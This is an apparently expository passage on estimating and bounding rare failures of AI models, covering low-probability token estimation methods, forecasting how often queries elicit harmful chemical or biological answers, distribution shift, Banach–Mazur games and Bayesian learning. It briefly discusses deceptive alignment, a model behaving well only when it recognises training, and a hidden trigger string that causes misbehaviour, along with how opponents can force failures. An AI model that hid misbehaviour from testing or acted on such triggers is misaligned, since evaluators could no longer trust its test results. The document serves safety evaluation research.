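One such method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), uses a model's final activation vector, a list of 512 numbers from which the last layer computes a score for every possible next token.

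1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the vectors.
2. Shift and transform the vectors so that their coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated.
3. Find the shortest transformed vector for which the model outputs the target token.
4. Split each recorded vector into a part a along the direction of that shortest vector and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, and take the share of the n² combinations that produce the target as the estimate.

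65,536 inputs give 4.3 billion combinations, but sorting the values of a avoids checking them one by one. The method needs about 1/√p samples if a and b contribute equally to the failure, or 10,000 for a failure of probability 10⁻⁸, but it does no better than plain sampling if only a matters.

The recombination assumes that a and b are independent, but step 2 guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. Suppose the pair (a, b) is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). Then a and b are uncorrelated, and their sum is never 2. But recombining them pairs a = 1 with b = 1 one time in 16, so QLD would assign a probability of about 6% to an impossible event. More samples don't remove this bias. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD a much larger budget, its performance levelled off below that of the two importance-sampling methods.

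The table gives their results as typical error factors, calculated from the mean squared error of the logarithms. A factor of 5 means that estimates are typically about five times too high or too low. The first row uses the best single guess for all the tokens in a distribution.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| QLD | 7 | 9 | 9 |
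| ITGIS | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| MHIS | 6 | 6 | 5 |

These figures make the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to tokens of known probability. Among other things, this replaced estimates of zero with small positive numbers. An engineer who doesn't already know the probabilities of similar failures could not make this adjustment.

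### Reaching a rare event in stages

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared the methods on the same benchmark without this adjustment and added their own method, GA-AMLS. It is a form of multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. An activation vector's margin is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, so the model outputs the target when the margin is positive.

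1. Start with 2,000 activation vectors from ordinary inputs.
2. Set a threshold that about 40% of the vectors exceed. Discard the rest and replace them with copies of the survivors.
3. Move every vector by up to 900 small random steps that favour typical activations, rejecting any step that would take it below the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, raising the threshold each time until it reaches zero, and multiply the surviving shares together.

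Roughly 23 rounds are enough to reach the rarest events in the benchmark, since 0.4²³ is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and no single round involves a rare event.

Parulekar and Liu scored the methods with a loss that penalises overestimates and underestimates by the same factor about equally. For the four-layer model, the average losses were 28 for GA-AMLS, 47 for QLD, 380 for MHIS and 707 for ITGIS. The two importance sampling methods, MHIS and ITGIS, did badly because they often returned zero. Even the best result is crude, since a method that always overestimated by a factor of 250 would also score about 28. A few very large errors can dominate these averages.

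The ranking of the methods also depends on whether underestimates or overestimates matter more. A safety audit may tolerate false alarms but not missed dangers. The loss that Wu and Hilton used is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Under a similar loss that stays finite for estimates of zero, QLD beat GA-AMLS on all three models because QLD tends to overestimate.

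GA-AMLS has a different bias, which comes from assuming in step 3 that activations follow a fitted heavy-tailed distribution. Its accuracy depends on how well that distribution fits. With a normal distribution, which makes extreme activations much rarer, 11 of 12 estimates for hexadecimal text were at least a thousand times too low, compared with one of 12 with the heavy-tailed distribution that Parulekar and Liu normally used. Like QLD, GA-AMLS may also count activation vectors that no text produces, and it takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD per estimate.

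The benchmark's reference probabilities are uncertain for the rarest events. A token of probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 2³² samples, so the estimate treated as its true probability has a standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu excluded the rarest tokens, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model. GA-AMLS had its clearest advantage on rare events, while QLD did better on the most common targets in the two larger models.

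All these results concern single tokens and models with at most four layers, and it is unknown whether they hold for large models. Parulekar and Liu also describe work on complete answers by Angell and colleagues (2026), who push a model's activations towards harmful answers to a fixed prompt, then use importance sampling to estimate how often the unaltered model would give such answers.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

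Large models usually generate text by random sampling, so the same query can produce a harmful answer on some attempts and not on others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. A test can measure this probability even if the query has never produced a harmful answer. The researchers use the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest probability among many more queries.

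Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. The method assumes that, for large n, −log Q(n) follows a power law in n. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives conditions under which this approximately holds. Jones and colleagues transform each probability p to −log(−log p), which turns the power law into a straight line against log n, and fit the line to the ten test queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

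Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. Going from 100 to 1,000 queries halves the exponent, and the power law predicts that each further tenfold increase will halve it again. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about 10⁻¹·⁵, or 3%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 18%.

To test their forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, or of a key word in it.

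The extrapolation's forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, which suggests that a minority were much further off. A simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the test queries had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence, and the simpler method underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extrapolation.

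The method depends on risk rising gradually from one query to the next. Suppose one query in ten million always produces a harmful answer and the rest are nearly safe. A test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly miss the dangerous one, and the ten riskiest queries in the test will provide no evidence of it. The test queries must also come from the same distribution as deployment queries, an assumption Jones and colleagues state explicitly.

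### What happens when the inputs change

If a model fails with probability 10⁻⁷ per query and answers a billion queries, the expected number of failures is

10⁻⁷ × 10⁹ = 100.

If queries fail independently with probability 10⁻⁷, a billion queries will nearly always produce between 70 and 130 failures, and the chance of no failures is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Yet the same model would pass a test of a million queries without an error about 90% of the time. These figures assume that the failure probability stays at 10⁻⁷, but it can change with the input distribution even if the model stays the same.

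Let μ be the old distribution and ν the new one. We call ν absolutely continuous with respect to μ if every set that is null under μ is also null under ν. A failure set that was null then stays null. The new distribution also has a density ratio w(x), which gives the factor by which inputs near x have become more common. If this ratio is never above W, then

ν(E) ≤ W · μ(E).

But W can be very large or infinite, so a small error rate may not stay small. Suppose the inputs consist of independent standard normal numbers and the model fails when the first exceeds 5.2, which has probability 10⁻⁷. Raising the mean of that number by 1 increases the failure probability to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, about 13,000 failures in a billion queries. Raising it by 5.2 makes the model fail half the time. Both new distributions are absolutely continuous with respect to the old one.

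Small changes in the probabilities of many parts of an input multiply together. If a failure requires ten particular tokens, each with probability 1/100, it has probability 10⁻²⁰. If each token becomes ten times as common, the probability rises by a factor of ten billion, to 10⁻¹⁰. ITGIS uses this effect to make failures easier to find, and an attacker can use it to cause them.

Go has only finitely many positions. If self-play could reach all of them, every opponent produces an absolutely continuous shift, even one that wins 97% of its games. The same is true of text whenever the original distribution gives every string positive probability. Absolute continuity therefore does not prevent frequent failures in these cases, and only the size of the ratio between the new and original probabilities matters.

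A shift is singular if it moves all the probability onto a set that was null before. Suppose pictures have a density in pixel space, and then a camera fault fixes the first pixel's brightness at exactly 0. A model that fails only when that pixel is exactly 0 goes from an error rate of zero to 100%. A model that fails whenever the pixel is below 10⁻⁷ also goes to 100%, from an error rate that was small but not zero. A singular shift can therefore raise the probability of a failure set to 1, whether the set was null before or only had a small probability.

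The set of pictures whose first pixel is exactly 0 is nowhere dense in pixel space both before and after the fault, so its category does not reflect this change.

One response to an unknown shift is to test on a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input the model could meet in deployment. Wu and Hilton suggest this for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well only while it recognises that it is in training. If the estimated probability of catastrophic behaviour on the broad distribution were low enough, the bound above would also limit that probability in deployment.

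Suppose no input is more than 10²⁰ times as common in deployment as in the broad distribution. For this bound to guarantee less than one expected catastrophe in a billion queries, the estimated probability of catastrophe under the broad distribution would have to be below 10⁻²⁹, whereas the rarest events in the language-model benchmark have a probability of about 10⁻⁹.

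## Failure over endless interaction: random sources and adaptive opponents

The bound ν(E) ≤ W · μ(E) limits how much a change in the input distribution can raise the failure probability of a single query. For n independent queries, the ratio between new and old probabilities can be as large as Wⁿ, and for an endless series there may be no finite ratio. Some requirements concern the whole series, such as "the assistant never reveals the password" or "the failure rate settles below one in a million". The failure set for such a requirement consists of data streams, which are infinite sequences of tokens, observations or interactions. Measure and category could only distinguish between no failures and some failures when the inputs were finite strings, but both are informative about sets of streams, and they can disagree.

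### When two streams are close

Suppose every entry of a stream comes from the same finite vocabulary of at least two tokens. *Simple strategies for Banach-Mazur games and fairly correct systems* (Brihaye and Menet, 2013) uses the standard distance, in which two streams that first differ at position k are 1/2^k apart. Streams are therefore close if they share a long prefix, or finite opening sequence, and a ball consists of all streams that start with a given prefix.

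No stream is isolated, because the next token can vary after any prefix. The space is complete, because streams that agree on longer and longer prefixes have a limit, so the Baire category theorem applies. The earlier definitions now have simple meanings:

- A set of streams is dense if every prefix has a continuation in the set.
- It is nowhere dense if, after any prefix, we can add finitely many tokens that rule the set out. The streams that never contain the token "yes" are an example, because adding one "yes" rules them out.
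- A failure is stable if some prefix already guarantees it. Revealing a password is a stable failure, since no later token can undo it. "The model fails infinitely often" has no stable failures, because after any finite record the model might never fail again.

A random source assigns a probability to every prefix. If it draws tokens independently from a fixed distribution with full support, every ball has positive probability, but each individual stream has probability zero.

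### The Banach–Mazur game

Two players build a stream together. The opener writes any non-empty finite sequence, the responder adds another, and they take turns forever. The responder wins if the resulting stream belongs to a target set T, which both players know from the start. Stanisław Mazur posed the original problem, about sets of real numbers, in the Scottish Book, a notebook of mathematical problems, and Stefan Banach solved it. For streams, the answer is:

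**The responder has a winning strategy if and only if T is comeagre.**

If T is comeagre, its complement is a union of nowhere dense sets A₁, A₂, …. On turn n, the responder adds tokens that rule out Aₙ. The final stream is in none of these sets, so it is in T. This is the proof of the Baire category theorem with two players making the choices.

For the converse, suppose that the responder has a winning strategy. At a position where the opener is about to move, call a stream "stuck" if it continues the sequence written so far, but every move by the opener, followed by the strategy's reply, leaves the stream. The streams stuck at a given position are nowhere dense, because any prefix that continues the position is a possible move for the opener, and no stream that continues the responder's reply is stuck there. A stream that is never stuck is the result of a game in which the responder followed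 the strategy, so it belongs to T. There are only countably many positions, so the complement of T is meagre.

John Oxtoby proved a general version in 1957. *On Effective Banach-Mazur Games and an application to the Poincaré Recurrence Theorem* (2025) describes his setting, in which the players choose smaller and smaller sets with non-empty interior instead of longer and longer sequences. The game can therefore also be played in pixel space.

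If T is a failure set, the responder represents an opponent who always gets another turn, and the opener represents everyone else who affects the stream, such as other users or the operator. This opponent can cause a failure whatever the others do if T is comeagre, and a defender in the responder's position can prevent one if T is meagre. A probability distribution describes a source that produces inputs with fixed odds and isn't trying to cause or prevent failure.

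The game also distinguishes two classifiers that random tests could not, one failing on the rationals and the other on the null but comeagre set B. If the players write the binary digits of an input, the responder can force the input into B but cannot force it to be rational, because the opener can rule out one rational number on each turn.

### A trigger string

Suppose a model misbehaves whenever its input contains a particular string of ten tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. The streams that contain this trigger form a comeagre set, because the responder can write the trigger on its first turn.

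They also have probability one if tokens are drawn independently from a fixed distribution with full support. If we cut the stream into blocks of ten tokens, each block is the trigger with the same positive probability q. The probability that none of the first n blocks is the trigger is therefore (1 − q)^n, which tends to zero as n grows.

Measure and category agree here, but neither reflects how long the failure takes to occur. If all tokens are equally likely, q is about 10⁻⁴⁷ and the trigger takes about 10⁴⁷ tokens to appear on average, whereas an opponent can produce it in ten.

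Full support is not enough if the probabilities can change over time, even when tokens are independent. Suppose a source produces a certain token with probability 1/(n + 1)² at step n, whatever came before. The probability that the token never appears is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16) … = 1/2,

even though every prefix has positive probability. *A note on Automatic Baire property* (2025) gives a condition that excludes such sources. A source is balanced if there is a constant c > 0 such that, after any prefix of positive probability, each token that can come next has probability at least c.

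A language model is balanced if it generates text from a fixed number of recent tokens, with unchanging weights and sampling settings. It has only finitely many possible contexts, so its next-token probabilities have a smallest positive value.

### A failure rate that never settles

Suppose we record only whether each answer in a stream is correct, and each answer fails independently with probability one in a million. By the strong law of large numbers, the share of failures so far converges to one in a million with probability one.

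The streams with this property are nevertheless meagre. After any prefix of length L, the responder can add 99L failures, which raises the failure rate to at least 99%, and then 9,900L correct answers, which lowers it to at most 1%. If the responder does this on every turn, the failure rate keeps swinging between these levels. The streams whose failure rate does not converge are therefore comeagre.

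The random source almost never behaves like this. The probability that 99L failures in a row follow the first L answers is 10^(−594L), and these probabilities sum over all L to about 10⁻⁵⁹⁴.

Tel Aviv University's *Measure and category* describes the same contrast for a random walk that moves one step up or down with equal probability. The walk's height divided by the number of steps tends to 0 with probability one, but on a comeagre set of walks it keeps returning arbitrarily close to both −1 and +1.

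The probability-one result depends on the source. If the model failed twice as often, the rate would settle at two in a million, and the streams on which it settles at one in a million would have probability zero. Doubling the failure rate makes no single outcome more than twice as likely, but the two distributions over endless streams are mutually singular. *Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability* (2023) makes the general point that dismissing the exceptional streams in the law of large numbers as negligible requires justifying the choice of distribution. It adds that sequences whose frequencies fluctuate substantially even over long periods are not rare in practice.

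In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues object to category instead. Replying to Belot's criticism of Bayesian learners, they argue that his topological conditions are self-defeating because they require extreme prior opinions about long-run frequencies. For example, if we treated "comeagre" as "almost certain", we would have to be almost certain, before seeing any data, that the failure rate will never settle. This is a good reason not to use category as a guide to belief, but it does not affect the game, which shows what an opponent with unlimited turns could bring about, however unlikely such an opponent is.

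### Why the notions agree for finite-state systems

Computer scientists who verify software and hardware often want to ignore runs that are possible but absurd. Brihaye and Menet give the example of a coin tossed forever. The claim "heads comes up at least once" is false only for the run that is all tails.

In *Temporal logics and model checking for fairly correct systems*, Varacca and Völzer (2006) call a system fairly correct if the runs that meet its specification form a comeagre set. Equivalently, the system meets its specification under some fairness assumption, which rules out runs such as those that ignore an available option forever.

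They proved that measure and category agree when the system has finitely many states, its random source is balanced, and the specification is ω-regular, meaning that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can check it. "The trigger appears" and "every request eventually gets an answer" are ω-regular. Under these conditions, the runs that satisfy the specification form a comeagre set exactly when they have probability one. "The failure rate settles at one in a million" is therefore not ω-regular, since measure and category disagree about it.

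The proof uses the Banach–Mazur game. Let T be an ω-regular set of runs.

1. Suppose that T is comeagre, so the responder can win. For ω-regular sets, the responder then also has a winning strategy that depends only on the system's current state. There are finitely many states, so every reply is shorter than some fixed length b.
2. At any moment, a balanced random source has probability at least c^b of producing the responder's next reply by chance. With probability one, it therefore does so infinitely often.
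3. We can treat everything in between as the opener's moves. The random run is then one that the responder's strategy could have produced, so it belongs to T. Hence T has probability one.
4. Suppose instead that T is not comeagre. For ω-regular sets one of the players always has a winning strategy, so the opener can force the run out of T. After the opening move, the opener is in the responder's position, with the complement of T as the target. By steps 1 to 3, a random run that starts with this move avoids T with probability one. The opening move has positive probability, so the probability of T is below one.

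For example, suppose a software agent is working, waiting or crashed. It can always return from waiting to working, it crashes with probability 10⁻⁹ at each working step, and it never recovers. "The agent eventually crashes" then has probability one and holds on a comeagre set. Both remain true if the crash probability is 10⁻³, although the agent then crashes about a million times sooner. An engineer can therefore tell whether an eventual crash is certain without knowing the probabilities, but needs them to estimate when it will happen.

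*A note on Automatic Baire property* credits the agreement to papers from 1976 and 1998 as well as to Varacca and Völzer. *Banach-Mazur Parity Games and Almost-sure Winning Strategies* (2018) states it for Markov chains, systems whose next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The language model with a fixed context length is a finite Markov chain if we take its recent tokens as its state. The theorem therefore covers text the model generates on its own, but not a conversation in which users choose their words in response.

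Varacca and Völzer also show that checking whether a finite system is fairly correct has no higher computational complexity than checking whether it is correct on every run. Their result covers specifications in linear temporal logic, a common language for describing how systems behave over time.

### Where the agreement ends

Brihaye and Menet extend the agreement to countable intersections of ω-regular sets. Under both notions of "large", a countable intersection of large sets is large, so if the two notions agree on every set in a countable list, they also agree on the intersection. One example is the condition that failures occur in unbroken runs of every length, which requires a run of n failures for each n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

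The agreement does not extend to properties that need a growing memory to check. Brihaye and Menet consider streams of 0s, 1s and 2s that split into blocks, each a word followed by its reverse, such as 012210. These streams form a comeagre set, because the responder can always repeat the opener's last move backwards.

If tokens are uniformly random, however, the probability p of such a stream is zero. The first 2n tokens form a mirrored block with probability 1/3ⁿ, and the rest of the stream must then have the same property. So

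p ≤ (1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + …) · p = p/2,

which is possible only if p = 0.

The number of states matters too. In *Stochastic Timed Automata*, Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues (2014) study systems with clocks, in which both the next action and the delay before it are random. One of their examples is a device that joins a network, picks an address at random and waits a limited time for another device to report that the address is taken. Clock readings are real numbers, so such a system has infinitely many states, and its probabilities can be arbitrarily small.

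They found that measure and category do not always agree for these systems. The two agree on safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Measure and category also agree on all ω-regular properties if runs are fair with probability one, meaning roughly that if a transition is available infinitely often, the system takes it infinitely often. Bertrand and colleagues prove this fairness for systems with a single clock and for a class they call weak reactive.

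### Fairness when states are continuous

If a system's state is a point in space, such as the position of a robot, each possible next state usually has probability zero. No run can visit all of them, so the usual definition of fairness fails. *Topological Fairness in Continuous-State Systems* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) replaces single states with balls. In the systems it considers, a controller chooses an action, and a random disturbance from a bounded region then shifts the result.

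The definition of topological fairness uses the countable collection of balls with rational centres and radii. A ball is available at a step if every point in it is a possible next state. A run is topologically fair if it visits, infinitely often, every ball that is available at infinitely many steps.

Runs are topologically fair with probability one, whatever the controller does. For each ball there is a positive number p such that, whenever the ball is available, the run enters it with probability at least p. So if the ball is available infinitely often, the run enters it infinitely often with probability one. Because there are only countably many balls, this holds with probability one for all of them at once.

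Anything that holds on every fair run therefore has probability one, but the converse is false. Nazeri and colleagues consider a random walk that starts at 0 and adds a uniformly random number between −0.1 and 0.5 at each step. It moves up by 0.2 on average and never by more than 0.5, so with probability one it eventually lands between 0.5 and 2. The run that moves down by 0.1 every time never gets there, but it is fair because it eventually leaves every ball behind, so no ball is available infinitely often.

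The topological fairness condition of Nazeri and colleagues uses the topology of the state space to determine which regions a run must visit. As they point out, it does not measure how large a set of runs is. Varacca and Völzer instead apply category to the space of runs.

For the random walk, the runs that reach the target form a comeagre set, because the responder can add upward steps after any finite stretch, choosing a short interval for each step rather than an exact value. Category therefore agrees with probability here, but fairness does not give this result.

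If the drift is reversed, so that each step is uniform between −0.5 and 0.1, the responder can still add enough upward steps to reach the target. The runs that reach it therefore remain comeagre, but their probability is now below one in a million. Topological fairness correctly gives no guarantee in this case. It guarantees only outcomes that have probability one, though it can miss some of them.

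Nazeri and colleagues also use fairness to design controllers that reach a target without leaving a safe region. For tame systems with bounded safe regions and box-shaped disturbances, their procedure, if it terminates, finds exactly the starting states from which a controller can succeed on every fair run. An earlier method divided the state space into a grid, but refining the grid could shrink the set of certified starting states to nothing.

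### Opponents with limited budgets

A real opponent cannot keep writing arbitrarily long sequences forever. The table shows how much the responder has to write to force each of five comeagre outcomes from Brihaye and Menet's work and the examples above.

| Outcome | Probability with independent, uniformly random entries | What the responder has to write |
|---|---|---|
| The ten-token trigger appears | 1 | ten tokens, once |
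| Runs of failures of every length | 1 | n failures on turn n |
| A failure at position 3, 6, 10, 15 or later in this series | 1 | enough to reach the next listed position, once |
| Mirrored blocks | 0 | as much as the opener just wrote, on every turn |
| Failure share swings between 1% and 99% | 0 | 9,999 times the whole stream so far, on every turn |

The last outcome soon requires too many queries to be practical. Starting from 1,000 queries, the total reaches ten million after one full swing, 10¹¹ after two and 10¹⁵ after three. At a billion queries a day, completing the third swing would take about 2,700 years.

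Brihaye and Menet prove that an outcome has probability one if the responder can force it with replies of bounded length. As in the proof for finite-state systems, this is because random inputs will produce any short reply infinitely often. The same holds if the replies can grow but depend only on the current state and the number of turns so far. Opponents with either restriction can force only outcomes that random inputs would eventually produce, but they can do so much faster, in some cases with ten tokens instead of 10⁴⁷.

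A responder who knows the current state and the length of the stream, but not the number of turns, can force every outcome that an unrestricted responder can. There are finitely many possible histories of a given length, so one long reply can include a suitable continuation for each of them in turn. The strategy for swinging the failure share uses the length of the stream, since the length of each reply is a multiple of L.

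However, an outcome can have probability one even if bounded replies cannot force it. The third outcome in the table has probability one, but the gaps between the listed positions keep growing. If replies are bounded, the opener can always stop far enough before the next listed position that the reply cannot reach it, then put a correct answer there.

Brihaye and Menet therefore change the rules so that, on each turn, the responder offers a finite list of continuations whose total probability, given the stream so far, is at least some fixed α > 0. The opener then chooses one. If the responder can win this game, the target has probability one. The converse holds for targets that are countable intersections of open sets. In the example, if each answer fails with probability ½, the responder can offer every continuation that ends with a failure at the next listed position. Their total probability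 is ½, and the opener must choose one.

Limiting an opponent's share of the traffic makes the swings in the failure rate smaller but does not prevent them. Suppose an opponent supplies at most 1% of the queries at any time, all of the opponent's queries fail, and the other queries fail once in a million. The opponent can push the long-run failure rate to about 1% but no higher, and can still keep it from settling by alternating longer and longer periods of attack and inactivity. The rate can then swing by about one percentage point, instead of across almost the whole range from 0 to 100%.

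One can also limit delays in the system itself. Ordinary fairness allows a system to ignore an available option for any finite time. Alur and Henzinger's *Finitary fairness* instead assumes that no such delay exceeds a fixed but unknown limit. This assumption makes it easier to prove that programs finish and allows computers without a shared clock to reach agreement even if some fail.

Yet the runs that satisfy this assumption are typically negligible in both senses. For coin tosses, the assumption would be that, for some fixed k, tails never comes up more than k times in a row. The responder can exceed any such limit by adding k + 1 tails, and a random coin will eventually exceed it with probability one. But the probability of getting more than 100 tails in a row somewhere in a million tosses is below 10⁻²⁴.

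## Learners that expect success yet fail on a topologically large set

A system that learns from an endless stream of data can also fail by never learning a truth that the stream contains. Its failure set is then the set of streams, or true states of the world, on which the learning method fails. Bayesian learners assign this set prior probability zero, even when it is comeagre.

### Doob's theorem and Freedman's exceptions

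A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over hypotheses. After each observation, it multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The new distribution is the posterior.

Suppose the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution θ. A prior is consistent at θ if, with probability one under θ, the posterior probability of every ball around θ tends to 1. Convergence cannot be guaranteed for every sequence of observations, because even a fair coin can land heads forever.

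Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, under mild technical conditions, any prior is consistent at every θ outside a set that the prior itself gives probability zero. The theorem requires different hypotheses to predict different data. Coin tosses, for example, can reveal a coin's bias but not whether it is a nickel or a dime.

The theorem can hold trivially. A learner that is certain from the start that a coin lands heads a third of the time is consistent only if that is the true rate, but its prior gives all other rates probability zero.

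David Freedman's papers of 1963 and 1965 examine how large the exceptional set can be. Each observation has finitely or countably many possible outcomes, and θ is the list of their probabilities (x₁, x₂, …). A sequence of such lists converges if every entry does. As Belot reports, the number of outcomes makes a great difference:

- With finitely many outcomes, a prior is consistent at θ exactly when θ is in its support, meaning that every ball around θ has positive prior probability. A prior with full support is therefore consistent everywhere.
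- With infinitely many outcomes, θ must still be in the support, but this is no longer enough. For any two distributions θ₀ and θ₁, some prior has θ₀ in its support and yet converges to θ₁ when θ₀ is true.

A prior can mislead a learner, as in the following example. We toss a fair coin until it lands heads and record the number of tosses, so outcome i has probability 1/2^i. A learner gives half its prior to the wrong hypothesis that the coin lands heads a quarter of the time. It divides the other half among hypotheses φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, where φₖ keeps the true relative probabilities of outcomes 1 to k and gives every larger outcome probability zero. The φₖ converge to the true distribution, so the true distribution is in the prior's support, but a single outcome above k permanently rules out φₖ.

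Let the prior weight of φₖ be proportional to e^(−4^k). If the largest of the first 1,000 outcomes is 10, which is typical, the surviving φₖ had a total prior weight of about 10^(−455,000). The wrong hypothesis fits the 1,000 observations worse than the truth by a factor of about (4/3)^1000, or 10¹²⁵, which is far too little to offset its larger prior weight. Its advantage over the surviving φₖ grows with more data, and its posterior probability tends to 1. This is consistent with Doob's theorem because the prior gives the true distribution probability zero.

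Freedman proved in 1965 that, when there are infinitely many outcomes, the pairs of a parameter θ and a prior for which the prior is consistent at θ form a meagre set. Priors converge in this setting if the average of every bounded continuous function of θ under them converges. It follows that a comeagre set of priors, all with full support, are each consistent only on a meagre set of parameters. By Doob's theorem, each of these priors nevertheless gives that meagre set probability one.

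Statisticians do not have to use a typical prior, though. One alternative draws the probability of outcome 1 uniformly, then the share of the remaining probability that goes to outcome 2, and so on, each independently. This prior is tail-free and consistent at every θ. Freedman's theorem is therefore a reason to choose priors carefully when there are infinitely many outcomes, not a proof that Bayesian learning fails there.

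### Miscalibrated forecasters

In forecasting, no choice of prior removes the problem. Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, considers a forecaster that gives a probability of snow each day, based on the record of earlier days. The day's discrepancy is 1 minus the forecast if it snows, and minus the forecast if it does not. The forecaster is high-low calibrated if its average discrepancy tends to zero over the days with forecasts of at least 50%, and also over the days with lower forecasts. (A group with only finitely many days does not count.)

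This is a weak requirement, because errors within each group can cancel out. But an opponent who controls the weather and knows the forecast can defeat any forecaster by making it snow exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Belot proves that every forecaster fails on a comeagre set of streams, by giving this opponent the responder's role in the Banach–Mazur game:

1. After L days, the responder adds 6L days of weather that contradicts the forecasts in this way.
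2. At least 3L of the new days fall into one of the two groups. If it is the group of low forecasts, each new day has a discrepancy above ½. The group contains at most L earlier days, each with a discrepancy above −½, so the group's average is now above ¼.
3. If it is the group of high forecasts, the same calculation puts the average at −¼ or lower.
4. The responder repeats this on every turn, so at least one of the two averages is this far from zero infinitely often and cannot converge to zero.

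There are only countably many computer programs, so a comeagre set of streams defeats every computable forecaster at once.

A Bayesian forecaster derives each forecast from a prior over whole streams. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that every such forecaster assigns probability one to being calibrated. Mark Schervish then showed that each forecaster fails on uncountably many streams. Dawid answered that the streams on which all computable forecasters fail must still be sparse, because every computable Bayesian forecaster gives them probability zero. Belot's theorem undercuts this answer, since the set of these streams is comeagre.

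The proof needs an opponent who can react to the forecast. Belot notes that forecasters who randomise can win some variants of the game. He also accepts that calibration in this limiting sense is far from practical statistics. He argues against the view that rationality requires a person to have Bayesian beliefs, and so to be certain of a success that is topologically rare.

### Belot's charge of immodesty

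*Bayesian Orgulity* generalizes the charge. Suppose we record each of a model's answers as 0 if it is correct and 1 if it is a failure, and ask a learner whether the model fails only finitely often. Let R be the set of infinite streams for which the answer is yes. R is countable, because each of its members is a finite prefix followed only by 0s. It is also dense, because any finite record could continue with correct answers forever, so no finite record settles the question.

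We count the learner as successful on a stream in R if its probability for R eventually stays at or above ½, and on any other stream if that probability eventually stays below ½. A learner that treats the answers as tosses of a fair coin gives R probability zero forever, even after a trillion correct answers in a row. It therefore fails on every stream in R and on no others, and R is both null and meagre.

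Belot calls a prior open-minded if, after any record, some continuation would raise its probability for R to at least ½ and another would lower it below ½. One such prior gives half its weight to the fair coin and divides the other half among the members of R, with shares of 9/10, 9/100, 9/1,000 and so on. A long enough run of answers that match one member of R raises the probability of R, because each answer halves the fair coin's weight but leaves that member's weight unchanged. An answer that contradicts the most probable remaining member of R lowers the probability, because it removes at least nine-tenths of R's weight but only half of the fair coin's. We can repeat this step until the probability falls below ½.

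Let Sₖ be the set of streams on which an open-minded learner's probability for R crosses ½ at least k times. Sₖ is open because the crossings happen within a finite prefix, and dense because any record can be continued in a way that forces k crossings. The set of streams that lie in every Sₖ is therefore comeagre, and on these streams the probability crosses ½ infinitely often. On one such stream, the model fails infinitely often, but each time the probability falls below ½, a long enough run of correct answers brings it back above.

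Yet the learner assigns probability zero to the set of such streams. By Lévy's upward theorem of 1937, for any given event, a Bayesian learner assigns probability one to the set of streams on which its probability for the event converges to 1 if the event occurs and to 0 if it does not.

Changing the prior also moves the failures without eliminating them. If we spread a tiny part of the fair-coin learner's prior over R, the new learner succeeds on every stream where the old one failed, but its own failure set is comeagre. Belot proves that every prior, open-minded or not, has an infinite failure set that is dense in the space of streams.

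Non-Bayesian methods face similar failures. What Belot objects to is that a Bayesian who knows all this must still give probability zero to being misled in the long run. He considers two ways out:

- A Bayesian could dismiss the troublesome streams as sceptical fantasies, like the idea that the outside world is an illusion. Belot replies that in this problem observation eventually rules out every false stream, so the comparison does not hold.
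- A Bayesian could declare open-minded priors irrational. Belot's counterexample is someone who watches a physical system that is probably chaotic but may be periodic with a very complicated pattern. It seems reasonable for this person never to treat the question as closed. In any case, the calibration theorem applies to all priors.

### Replies about topology and additivity

Cisewski and colleagues, who object to category as a guide to belief, attribute two requirements to Belot. The first is never to give probability one to a meagre set of streams. The second is to give probability zero to every hypothesis that is such a set.

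The fair-coin prior violates the first requirement, and so does every other prior under which the order of the observations does not matter, because all such priors assign probability 1 to the frequencies converging. A prior that meets the second requirement must assign probability 1 to the running frequencies returning forever to values arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1, and no evidence can lower that probability.

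No prior can meet the first requirement for all sets, since every prior gives probability zero to some comeagre set. Belot accepts this, but adds that one might have hoped such sets would be of no obvious interest. His complaint therefore depends on what the particular sets contain, namely the streams on which the learner fails. Even if comeagre sets do not generally deserve high probability, it does not follow that learners should be certain that they will succeed.

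Cisewski and colleagues propose judging modesty by whether evidence can settle disagreements. They use a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. Under this theorem, two learners who agree on which events have probability zero are each certain that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event will shrink to zero as they share more data. A dogmatic learner does badly by this standard because its disagreements with others persist.

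However, the theorem assumes that learners agree on which sets have probability zero, and some of these learners do not. The fair-coin learner assigns R probability zero and the open-minded learner assigns it ½, so the theorem does not cover this pair.

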